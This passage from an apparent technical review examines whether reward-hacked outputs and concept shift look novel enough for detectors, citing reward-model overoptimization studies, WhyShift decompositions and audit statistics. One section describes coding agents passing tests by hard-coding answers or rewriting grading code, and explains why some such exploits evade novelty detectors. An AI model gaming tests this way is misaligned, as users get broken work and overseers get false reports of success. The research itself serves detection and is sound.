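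This pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. When GPT-4 judged quality, the results fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. But correcting for length during training did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that a model can still exploit other flaws after one is corrected.

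### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes exploited outputs in the most detail. Its models are now old, but its design separates errors that reward models share from errors peculiar to one of them. The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from different random starting points and turned each copy into five reward models for each task. The 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. One group averaged 69.3% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

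Combining reward models helped in a test with best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task. As scored by a larger reward model, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat unoptimized ones 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% with five combined models from the same pretrained copy and 90% with five from different copies.

Reinforcement learning against the most diverse ensembles still produced five changes that the researchers regard as reward hacks. All the reward models in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

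A helpful assistant exploited the reward models by writing lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was about the same for preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, roughly half the assistant's answers were lists. Three of the five reward models had the same effect when used alone.

Lists are a familiar form, making up 8% of ordinary answers. A novelty threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary answers can therefore reject at most five-eighths of the ordinary lists, even if it rejects nothing else. If the optimizer's lists resemble ordinary ones, at least 37.5% of them will pass, and about 95% will if the novelty score doesn't depend on format. The optimizer's lists may have been unusual in other ways, for example by breaking a simple answer into a dozen points, and then a detector could reject more of them.

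Counting lists across a batch is much more effective. An alarm set to flag any batch in which at least five of 20 answers are lists would flag about 2% of batches if 8% of answers were still lists, and over 99% once the share had reached 50%. Someone would still have to judge whether the change was an improvement, as with any batch test.

Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post in the same order, allowing gaps. These changes are less familiar, but whether a detector would flag a given summary depends on how much length varied before optimization. Suppose the lengths of ordinary and optimized summaries are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, averaging 30 and 60 words respectively. A detector that rejects the longest 5% of ordinary summaries would pass 9% of the optimized ones if the standard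 deviation is 10 words, but 56% if it is 20.

On a second summarization task, the researchers rewarded factual consistency with the source. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer claims to get wrong. A single short summary without numbers looks ordinary, and a reader who hasn't seen the source might not notice anything missing.

Disagreement between the reward models did not reveal any of these hacks. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the reward models extrapolating in the same way. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. Training the language model may push its outputs into a distant region where all the reward models make the same error.

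If that is right, the hacks looked familiar only because novelty was scored by disagreement. A distance score might have flagged them. The researchers recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data, but they didn't measure how far individual outputs had moved. The explanation is more plausible for a summary twice the usual length than for a list, since the preference data already contained many lists.

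The reward models agreed on hacks, but as training went on, they agreed less about how to rank several summaries of the same post. Both can happen because an error common to all the summaries doesn't affect their ranking. If every summary is too long, the ranking depends on finer details, about which the reward models may well disagree. Engineers who monitor disagreement could therefore see it rise and still get no warning about the length.

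Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and the other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. They detected more reward hacking with PaLM 2, probably because the T5 judge shared some of the proxies' errors.

### Outliers in a reward model's features

Other experiments suggest that exploited outputs do look unusual, at least in a suitable feature space. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with an information bottleneck. It compresses each answer X into a set of features S that should retain what predicts the human preference Y and discard the rest. Training aims to maximize

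I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets how strongly the model discards irrelevant detail.

To find answers that exploited the reward model, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, missing the user's intent, and a lot of repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the answers GPT-4 identified lay far from those the language model had given before reinforcement learning. In one training run against an ordinary reward model, an index of these outliers jumped between steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high.

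*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, extended the test to four language models and 15 datasets and replaced the index with the Mahalanobis distance. Answers that exploited the reward model were much farther from the original distribution than ordinary answers. Answers that GPT-4 classified as normal stayed close to that distribution even after reinforcement learning, so training alone didn't explain the larger distances.

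The researchers also tested whether penalizing distance during training would help. On potentially harmful prompts, GPT-4 rated Llama2-7B's answers better with the penalty than without it in 39.2% of comparisons, worse in 16.3%, and tied in the rest. On prompts that asked for help, the advantage was small, at 28.2% against 24.2%. The penalty would probably have helped little if exploited answers had all looked familiar in this feature space.

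The result depends heavily on the features and distance measure. In an ordinary reward model's feature space, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploited answers. Even with the bottleneck, ordinary and exploited answers overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and all the cosine distances were close to zero. Adding a standard distance score to a standard reward model is therefore unlikely to separate ordinary from exploited answers as clearly as the 2025 study reports.

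The study also introduces the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), the share of the optimized model's answers whose distance is above a threshold that fewer than about 1% of ordinary answers should exceed. The MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. It resembles the miss rate, but it is a share of all answers, while the miss rate is a share of only the exploited ones. If the MOP is 30% and 40% of answers are exploited, the detector must miss at least a quarter of the exploited answers. If the MOP is the same but only 20% are exploited, the detector could miss anywhere from none to all of them.

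Relying on GPT-4's labels probably makes exploitation look more novel than it is. Pages of repetition are easy to recognise and also likely to be outliers. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error matches none of the listed symptoms, so GPT-4 may well label it normal, which would exclude it from the sample. Exploits of that kind are the most likely to pass a novelty detector.

Highly rated answers can also look distant in the reward model's features for a mathematical reason. If the reward is a linear function of the features, as Miao and colleagues assume in one of their proofs, an answer rated z standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of at least z, whether it is excellent or exploits a flaw in the reward model. With ten normally distributed features, the most distant 1% of answers have distances above 4.8, so a detector with that cutoff would flag any answer rated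 five standard deviations above average. With 100 features, the cutoff rises to 11.7, and an answer with the same rating could pass.

### Divergence over visited states

For agents that act over many steps, researchers can also use the occupancy measure, which is the share of time that a policy spends in each state and on each action. A small change at every step can alter this measure drastically.

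Suppose a robot walks down a corridor for 100 steps and, at each step, has a 0.1% chance of turning into a side room and staying there. It ends up in the room in 9.5% of runs. If optimization raises the chance to 2% per step, that figure rises to 86.7%. The KL divergence at each step in the corridor is only 0.04, but a monitor that records where the robot finishes would register a large shift. The room is still not novel, because nearly one in ten ordinary runs ends there.

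According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) use occupancy measures to explain geometrically how the best policy for the proxy diverges from the best policy for the true reward. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Optimization pushes the policy onto a face, where the proxy and the true reward may point in different directions.

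A small example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall as an optimizer increases the proxy. A robot divides its day between task A, task B and idling. The true reward is 3 for a full day on A and 1 for a full day on B, but the proxy reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. The robot starts with 20% of its time on each task. An optimizer that follows the steepest increase in the proxy first uses up the idle time and reaches 40% on A and 60% on B, which raises the true reward from 0.8 to 1.8. It can then increase the proxy only by replacing A with B. When the robot spends the whole day on B, the proxy is at its maximum of 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

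The true reward follows the same kind of path as Gao and colleagues' gold score, although the robot only performs tasks that it performed before optimization. A detector that checks one moment at a time would therefore raise no alarm. Monitoring the occupancy measure would show that B's share of the day had risen from 20% to 100%.

According to Aouad and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) also study the trade-off between raising a reward and shifting a policy's distribution, under assumptions about the proxy. Limiting that shift can be a sensible safeguard, but both robots show that the shift can be large even when the policy exploits the proxy using only familiar states.

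### How familiar exploited outputs look at each level

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears once it is clear which level each one compares. Most of the entries below for single outputs are judgements, because only the InfoRM work measured a distance for each answer.

| Exploit | A single output | A feature counted over a batch | Agreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
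| List-format answers (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Probably familiar | Share rises from about 8% to about 50% | All see an improvement |
| Longer summaries with more copying (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Depends on how much ordinary summaries vary | Length and copying roughly double | All see an improvement |
| Short summaries with fewer numbers (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Probably familiar | Length and share of numbers fall | All see an improvement |
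| Excessive caution, missed intent, repetition (Miao and colleagues) | Unusual with the bottleneck, not reliably so without it | Share of outliers rises sharply | Not measured |

Exploitation was visible at the batch level in every case, but successful optimization is visible there too. The feature counts also benefited from hindsight, because Eisenstein and colleagues chose which features to count after examining the outputs. An engineer choosing in advance might not have thought to count the numbers in summaries.

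How well a novelty detector catches single exploited outputs probably changes during training. The proxies in the experiments by Gao and colleagues overstated the gold score well before it peaked, while the share of outliers in the runs by Miao and colleagues stayed low at first. If both patterns occur in the same run, the detector would miss most of the earliest exploited outputs and become more useful as the exploitation got worse. This hypothesis combines results from different models and tasks, so an experiment should test it.

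### An experiment to measure the share

The gold-model design provides most of what the experiment needs. For each of about 1,000 prompts not used to train the proxy, researchers would collect several hundred answers from an unoptimized language model and score them with both the proxy and the gold model. They could then draw subsets of these answers to simulate best-of-n sampling for many values of n. For reinforcement learning, they would save copies of the model throughout the run and sample answers from each.

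Experimenters have to define an exploited answer before running the test. One reasonable choice is to count an answer as exploited if its proxy score is in the top 5% of ordinary answers to the same prompt and its gold score is below the median. Comparing answers within each prompt matters because a 500-word answer may be normal for one question and bizarre for another. For the same reason, the novelty threshold should accept 95% of ordinary answers to each prompt, or at least to each type of prompt.

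One novelty score would not be enough, because the InfoRM results depend so much on the feature space. The researchers should compare at least the answer's probability under the original model, the Mahalanobis distance in the proxy's own features, the same distance in the features of an unrelated network, and disagreement between several reward models. For each, they should report the miss rate at every value of n and every stage of training, and how often the detector flags answers that score high on both the proxy and the gold model. A detector that flags 60% of both exploited and excellent answers is only detecting that the optimizer selected them.

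The sample has to contain enough exploited answers to estimate their pass rate precisely. If 150 of the 1,000 selected answers are exploited and half of those pass, the 95% margin of error for the pass rate is about eight percentage points. With 600 answers per prompt, the researchers could form six separate groups of 100, which would give 6,000 selected answers for n = 100, although answers to the same prompt aren't fully independent.

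Errors in the gold model could distort the result more than a small sample would. Suppose 100 of 1,000 selected answers exploit the proxy, and half of those pass the detector. If the gold model identifies all 100 but also wrongly marks down 5% of the 900 sound answers, it adds 45 false cases. If 95% of those false cases pass the detector, the measured miss rate is 64% instead of 50%. The gold model should therefore be trained on different data from the proxy, and people should check a random sample of the answers it marks down.

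Existing data could provide an easier first test. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines reward-hacking material from eleven public datasets and uses it to compare six language models as detectors. Researchers could compute novelty scores for the labelled cases if they also had ordinary outputs from the models that wrote them, to serve as a reference distribution. Without those, an output might look unusual only because a different model wrote it.

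*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses six controlled training runs, each with a reference estimate of when the hacking began, and scores detectors by how far their estimates are from that point. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning in a fixed sequence of steps failed to trigger in three of the six runs. Computing a novelty score on such runs would show whether the score rises before the hacking starts, at the same time, or only once the exploited outputs have become extreme.

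## Changed labels and proxy exploitation in real data and deployed systems

Researchers need correctly labelled real records from before and after a shift to learn how often the labelling rule changes in practice. Census and traffic records are a good source because they include outcomes as well as inputs. Evidence on AI systems that exploit a proxy is thinner and consists mostly of individual cases.

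### Splitting a loss of accuracy in two

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place or period and tested them in another. They estimated how much of the lost accuracy came from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in P(y|x). Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers five datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic.

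The difficulty is that the two places have different mixes of inputs, so a simple comparison of error rates confuses the two causes. Liu and colleagues used a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which compares the places on the inputs they have in common. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in the old and new data, the shared distribution S gives it a weight proportional to

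p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The weight is large only if the input is common in both places. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error at x under the old rule and R_Q(x) its average error under the new one. The total increase in error is then the sum of three parts:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of changing the rule on the shared inputs
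- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones.

Suppose a bank's model has an error rate of 10% for salaried applicants and 20% for the self-employed. The bank opens a branch in another region, where the rates are 15% and 30%. Salaried people make up 80% of applicants in the old region and 20% in the new one, so the shared distribution is half and half. The overall error rises from 12% to 27%. Moving from the old mix of applicants to the shared one adds 3 points, the changed rule adds 7.5, and moving from the shared mix to the new one adds 4.5. The changed rule therefore accounts for half the increase, and the change in inputs for the other half.

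That half depends partly on the choice of S. The changed rule would account for 6 of the 15 points if we measured it on the old region's mix of applicants, and for 9 if we used the new region's mix. Liu and colleagues also have to estimate the weights, using a classifier like the one in adversarial validation. Inputs that occur in only one place get no weight, so any loss on them counts as an effect of changed inputs.

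### The shares in census and traffic data

The table gives the results for seven shifts, using XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

| Prediction | Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Same address as a year ago | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
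| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of a road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues chose these examples to cover a wide range of shifts, and constructed the last one by sampling people by age. Their broader result covers 169 pairs of places or periods. They write in the introduction that 80% of these pairs lost accuracy mainly because P(y|x) changed, but later in the paper they give the figure as 87.2%.

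They describe all 169 as pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, which seems to conflict with the rest of the paper. The six natural settings contain only 169 possible pairs in total (50 for each of three census tasks, 13 for accidents, and three each for taxis and years), and one of those, New York from 2010 to 2017, lost only 6.4 points. Changed rules probably do dominate these data, but neither percentage is precise.

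Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause. In Puerto Rico, the relationship between the inputs and income differed most for people with a college education in jobs such as management, finance and teaching. They guessed that language mattered in these jobs, so they added English proficiency from the census, which reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable made no significant difference when the model was moved from California to South Dakota, so which variable helps depends on where the model will be used.

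DISDE measures why accuracy fell, not whether the inputs changed enough to set off an alarm, so a novelty detector would not necessarily have missed 80% or more of these failures. A test on a whole batch would probably detect the difference between California's workforce and Puerto Rico's. An alarm that checks one record at a time would be much less useful, because the changed-rule part of the accuracy loss comes, by construction, from records that are common in both places. For example, a teacher in California and a teacher in Puerto Rico can have identical entries in every column but different chances of earning $50,000.

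Most of the 169 pairs also involve a move between places, whereas a deployed model more often stays in one place as time passes. Changed inputs were prominent only in the shifts over time, and in the New York example the changed rule accounts for less than one point of lost accuracy. If that example is typical, WhyShift overstates the problem for a model that stays in one place. A change of population doesn't always change the rule either. When Liu and colleagues split five standard datasets by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model available for that group.

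### Whether later studies confirm the result

The largest follow-up, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), applied DISDE to 7,650 pairs of US states and again found mainly changed rules. But it used the same three census tasks, and its plots show only the 500 pairs in each task with the largest losses from a changed rule, a selection that is bound to make such losses look important. Stronger evidence comes from giving a model 32 labelled examples from the new state, which raised its F1 score on the health-insurance task by an average of 1.2 points across all pairs and 5.4 points across those 500. New labels should help most where the old rule fits worst, so this supports DISDE's ranking of the pairs.

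*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the 2025 revision of the WhyShift paper, expanded the study to eight datasets and still found that changed rules were the most common kind of shift. The number of pairs rose only from 169 to 172, so the new datasets probably had little effect on the overall share.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, classifies six WhyShift settings much as the original paper did. Changed rules dominate in three moves between states, and changed inputs dominate in the New York example and two constructed age shifts. This isn't an independent replication, because the study used the original data and software and reports no percentages.

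Cheng and colleagues use a second measure of "concept shift", taken from an earlier benchmark called TableShift, that has the same blind spot as novelty detection. They train a network on the old data, feed it the old and new inputs, and compare the mean and covariance of its internal activations. The calculation doesn't use the new labels, so the measure would be zero under pure concept shift.

Their tests also suggest that tabular records can contain too little information to reveal even a new class. They removed one class at a time from the training data, trained seven kinds of model on the rest, and treated low confidence as a sign of the missing class. On two of the four datasets, every model had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. On the other two, which describe wines, AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. Their rule was crude, labeling a record as novel whenever the model's confidence fell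 within a fixed interval, so a finer score might do better.

These findings should not carry over directly to images. Liu and colleagues expect changed rules to be rarer there, because people label a photograph by looking at it, and the pixels contain most of the information they need. A census record, by contrast, leaves out most of what determines a person's income.

### Changes over time in lending, medicine and industry

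When a bank or hospital keeps a model for years, alarms on the inputs often don't coincide with the model's errors. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tables ordered by time, measures shift by the disagreement between several networks and plots it against the model's errors. On a dataset of loan defaults, the model appeared to improve over time despite the shift.

*TabReD* offers the explanation that outcomes can become easier to predict. Even then, an old model may do worse than one trained on newer data. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 8%, but a model trained on recent loans would have an error rate of 6%. The bank would see an improvement even though the old rule had become less accurate than the best one available. Even someone who has the labels can therefore miss a changed rule if they look only at the error rate.

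False alarms are also common. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every test for a change in the inputs was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. Eck and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100,000 records in each sample, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is enough for significance at the 5% level, and almost all real processes change by more than that from one year to the next.

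This also makes pure concept shift difficult to document in a deployed model. An investigator would need the later outcomes, proof that outcomes had changed for the same kind of input, and evidence that the distribution of inputs had not changed. With enough data, a test will nearly always detect some small change in the inputs. The practical question is whether that change was large enough to set off the alarm that the bank or hospital uses.

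Credit analysts also use a KS statistic, but to measure how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who don't. When the statistic falls, the framework in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (2026) tests whether a different mix of borrowers could explain the fall, then whether covariate shift could. It attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself, which it treats as concept drift. For example, if the statistic falls from 40 to 30 and the first two causes explain 6 points, the other 4 count as concept drift. Because the analyst doesn't measure concept drift directly, the estimate will be too large if the correction for covariate shift misses a change in the inputs.

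The subprime mortgages described earlier are the closest financial example of a documented change in the rule linking inputs to labels. But lenders were also choosing whom to lend to, so the case doesn't separate the effect of the changed rule from the effect of those choices.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the usual medical example, a new treatment protocol that changes the link between patients' features and their outcomes. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain record used to return to hospital within a month, and a new programme of home visits reduces this to 12%. The patients look the same on admission, but a model trained before the programme now overestimates their risk by two-thirds. The hospital might then send nurses to people who no longer need them.

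*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) argues that covariate and concept shift often occur together, since a change in clinical practice or coding standards can affect both the recorded inputs and the definition of the outcome. When a hospital changes its diagnostic coding system, a detector will almost certainly raise an alarm. Staff may then fix the codes and assume they have solved the problem, even if the definition of the outcome has also changed.

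An average can also hide a changed rule that affects only some patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether performance has dropped a lot in any subgroup, then whether a shift in a few named variables explains the drop. An explanation counts as potentially important if the test fails to reject it. The test will reject few explanations when there is little data, so a hospital could get a long list of possible causes for a drop in a small group of patients.

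There is some evidence from industry that engineers consider the blind spot worth paying to fix. The telecoms company Ericsson uses machine-learning models to detect anomalies in routers. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) describe a drift detector built for use there that asks experts to label a small share of the data. They chose this design partly because the rule linking inputs to labels can change without the inputs changing. Their results compare detection methods, so they don't show how often Ericsson's own data underwent a pure concept shift.

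### Similar molecules with very different effects

A model can make familiar-looking errors even if the rule never changes, provided a small change in the input can greatly change the correct output. Activity cliffs are a well-known example from chemistry. They are pairs of molecules with very similar structures but very different potency against the same biological target. Chemists often require at least a tenfold difference in potency. A small change to one part of a molecule can cause such a difference if that part has to fit into a protein.

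Chemists usually record potency on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold difference is one unit. Suppose the true values for two molecules are 6 and 7, and the model's predictions for them differ by δ or less. Its two errors must add up to at least 1 − δ, so at least one is (1 − δ)/2 or more. With δ = 0.1, the model is wrong by at least 0.45 units on one of the molecules, which is nearly a factor of three in potency. For a hundredfold difference, the same calculation gives 0.95 units, or nearly a factor of nine.

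A distance score can't solve this, because a molecule whose neighbour is in the training data is about as familiar as a new input can be. This resembles the construction by Ben-David and colleagues in which training and target inputs alternate along a line, except that the cliff occurs naturally. A model can learn a cliff, though, unlike a changed rule. If the training data contain many pairs that differ in the same part of the molecule, a flexible model can make different predictions for the two neighbouring molecules, and the bound no longer implies a large error.

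Activity cliffs also matter for optimization. A chemist who uses a model to search for potent drugs will examine many close relatives of known drugs, since the model is most confident about them. Those that are far less potent than the known drugs will be among the most overrated candidates, and they will look like good drugs.

### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Automatic tests often check the work of coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Passing these tests is a proxy for writing a program that does what the user wants. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and how safety measures fail. It describes a report by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, of models exploiting the visible tests or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. The survey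 treats these cases as examples that depend on the particular tasks and tools, not as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs.

A novelty detector would probably respond very differently to the two kinds of exploit. Suppose a user asks for a function that calculates monthly loan repayments, and the tests check three loans. An agent could write a function that recognises those loans and returns the stored answers. Ordinary programs are full of conditions and constants, such as a tax calculator's rate for each income band, so a detector that reads the code might well accept this one. An agent that rewrites the program that marks its work does something few legitimate solutions require, and engineers could catch it with a simple rule about which files the agent may change.

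Whether an exploit looks unusual also depends on the reference distribution. Exploits may stand out when engineers compare an agent's actions with those of the model before optimization. But if the reference is the optimized agent's own actions from last month, an exploit that was already common then will look normal.

Exploits can also distort estimates of what a model can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In a June 2026 post, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

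A modest amount of cheating can produce a wide range of time horizon estimates, because the horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 35 honestly, passes 25 by cheating and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 35% if it counts as failure, and 47% if the tester leaves those attempts out. The first figure implies a time horizon longer than these tasks, while the other two imply a shorter one. If success rates decline slowly as tasks get longer, the estimates can be far apart. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore shows how much a score can depend on someone recognising the exploits, but not how often the model cheated or whether the cheating looked unusual.

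Benchmark contamination is an even harder case. A model that saw the test questions during training can give the right answers from memory. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions, according to several surveys cited by Ulurmak and Kurban. A remembered answer may be identical to one the model would produce by solving the problem, in which case no novelty score computed from the answer could separate the two. The individual answer is fine, but the tester draws the wrong conclusion from the score, which testing on new questions would reveal.

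### Why recorded cases are a biased sample

Exploits are recorded only when somebody notices them, so if people notice strange outputs more often than ordinary ones, the record will make exploitation look stranger than it is. Suppose agents produce 1,000 exploits, of which 700 look ordinary and 300 look strange. If reviewers notice 10% of the ordinary-looking ones and 80% of the strange ones, they record 70 and 240. Ordinary-looking exploits then make up 23% of the record, although they are 70% of the total.

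More generally, if π is the true share that look ordinary, and reviewers notice a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the rest,

recorded share = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

The recorded share equals the true share only if a and b are equal. Published collections of exploits usually include neither figure, so the same record is consistent with very different values of π. If the recorded share is 23%, the true share is also 23% when a and b are equal, but about 70% when b is eight times a.

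The size of the bias depends on how people find the exploits. A reviewer who skims code for anything suspicious will miss exploits in neat code. A hidden test with different loans would catch the stored-answer function however ordinary it looked, so cases found that way should be more representative, but the test may still miss an exploit that also works on its loans. Ulurmak and Kurban's distinction between examples and prevalence estimates therefore matters, because neither a few striking cases nor a short list shows how common exploitation is.

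A similar bias probably affects the record of changed labels. A bank that receives an alarm about its inputs has a reason to investigate and may then discover that the default rate has changed too. Without an alarm, it may find out only when the losses arrive. Solozobov gives the wait for outcomes as 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A bank that refits its model on a fixed schedule may replace the old one before anyone works out why it was failing. The WhyShift comparisons avoid this bias because the researchers had labels for every pair and did not wait for an alarm before comparing them.

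## Detection with labels, audits and delayed outcomes

True labels can reveal a changed rule because, unlike the inputs, they come from the new rule. In the recession example, applicants with a certain income and debt used to default 4% of the time and now default 10%. Suppose the bank follows 100 of their loans to the end and raises an alarm if eight or more default. The alarm would go off 4.8% of the time if the default rate were still 4%, and 79% of the time at the new rate of 10%.

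Labels take money and time to get. An expert may have to inspect each case, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid. To learn whether the applicants it turns down would have repaid, the bank has to lend to some of them and risk losing the money. If 20 of 100 such loans fail and each failure costs $10,000, those labels cost $200,000, less the interest on the other 80.

### How many outputs to check

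In an audit, a person checks a sample of outputs against their true value. If a share p of all outputs are exploits and the checker recognises every exploit, n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If exploits occur at a rate of 2%, it takes 149 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks is roughly 3/p, where p is the rate, so a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the checker recognises only half of the exploits, the effective rate falls from 2% to 1% and the number of checks rises to 299.

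If an audit of 149 outputs finds no exploits, we can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below 2%. At a rate just under that limit, a million outputs would include almost 20,000 exploits.

Checking the outputs with the highest proxy scores first can reduce the work, since an optimizer that exploits the proxy selects for high scores. If all the exploits are in the top-scoring 5% of outputs, the rate there is 2%/5% = 40%, and six checks are enough. But the saving depends on where the exploits are, which the auditor doesn't know beforehand.

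| Share of exploits in the top 5% of scores | Exploit rate there | Chance that six checks find one | Checks there for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 95% | 6 |
| Half | 20% | 74% | 14 |
| One tenth | 4% | 22% | 74 |
| None | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Exploits can easily lie outside the top scores. A broker who needs an applicant to pass the bank's threshold has no reason to coach the applicant further, so coached applications may cluster just above it. Automatic tests of a program often give only a pass or a fail, so the score can't rank the programs that pass. If 60% of programs pass and all the exploits are among them, checking only those programs raises the exploit rate among checked programs from 2% to 3.3%, and the auditor still needs 89 checks.

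A cautious auditor can check six of the top-scoring outputs and, if they are sound, another 149 chosen at random from all outputs. This takes 4% more checks than the random audit alone, and the 95% chance of finding an error does not depend on a guess about the scores.

### A running test of the error rate

An audit measures a model's accuracy once, but a bank or hospital needs to know whether its model is still accurate from month to month. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every month makes a false alarm more likely. If each test uses fresh data and has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 71%.

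Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that remains valid however often engineers look at it. It tracks the model's risk, meaning its expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Engineers choose a tolerance ε, the increase in risk that they are willing to accept, and a false-alarm probability δ. The test then has three steps:

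- From labelled data collected before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original risk.
- After each new label, update a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the average risk since monitoring began.
- Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε.

If the average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than ε, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ. This guarantee applies for as long as the monitor runs, because the lower bound is built to hold at all times at once. It requires independent cases and a loss with known upper and lower limits, but the data may drift in any way.

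Suppose the bank's model was wrong about 10% of 1,000 past loans. In one of the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a sample of that size gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, so U would be roughly 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off when the lower bound passes 17.5%. If the error rate has been 25% since monitoring began, a Hoeffding bound calculated once with 97.5% confidence would pass that level after about 330 labels. The same kind of bound needs more labels if it has to hold at all times, although bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses need fewer extra labels.

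The test does not raise an alarm for shifts that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas applied it to a network that reads handwritten digits, using several kinds of altered image. The alarm went off consistently only when the digit was moved within the frame, though to a person this looks like the mildest change. On CIFAR-10 photographs with three strengths of artificial fog, only the thickest fog did enough harm to trigger the alarm. These experiments altered the images rather than the labels, but the test uses only the losses, so it would respond the same way if a change in the labelling rule had caused them.

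One weakness is that the average includes the years when the model did well. Suppose the model has handled 10,000 loans with an error rate of 10%, and the rate then jumps to 25%. The average doesn't reach 17.5% until another 10,000 loans have come in. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then changes to an average time to a false alarm of at least 1/δ steps, which is only 20 for δ = 5%. A bank that wants at least 10,000 loans between false alarms on average has to set δ at 0.01%, so each alarm requires stronger evidence. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) studies the same problem and finds that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in risk grows.

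The test also works if only some cases get a label, but then it tracks the error rate among those cases. If the bank investigates only the applications that a novelty detector flags, the test will estimate the error rate on unfamiliar inputs and miss the familiar-looking errors. Investigating a random sample of all cases avoids this.

### What a change in loss can hide

The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that the most widely studied and applied drift detectors are those that monitor the learner itself. Most of them look for a rise in its errors. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) prove that such a rise is a reliable sign that the model should be retrained if the lowest achievable loss stays constant. If the problem becomes harder or easier, the loss can rise when retraining wouldn't help, or fail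 to rise when it would.

The recession can produce a false alarm of this kind. When the default rate for a group rises from 4% to 10%, a model that predicts repayment for everyone in the group makes more errors. But repayment is still the best yes-or-no prediction, so retraining wouldn't reduce them. (It would help if the bank used the predicted probability to set interest rates.)

The loss can also stay the same while the model becomes outdated. Suppose the model predicts repayment for everyone, and applicants fall into two groups:

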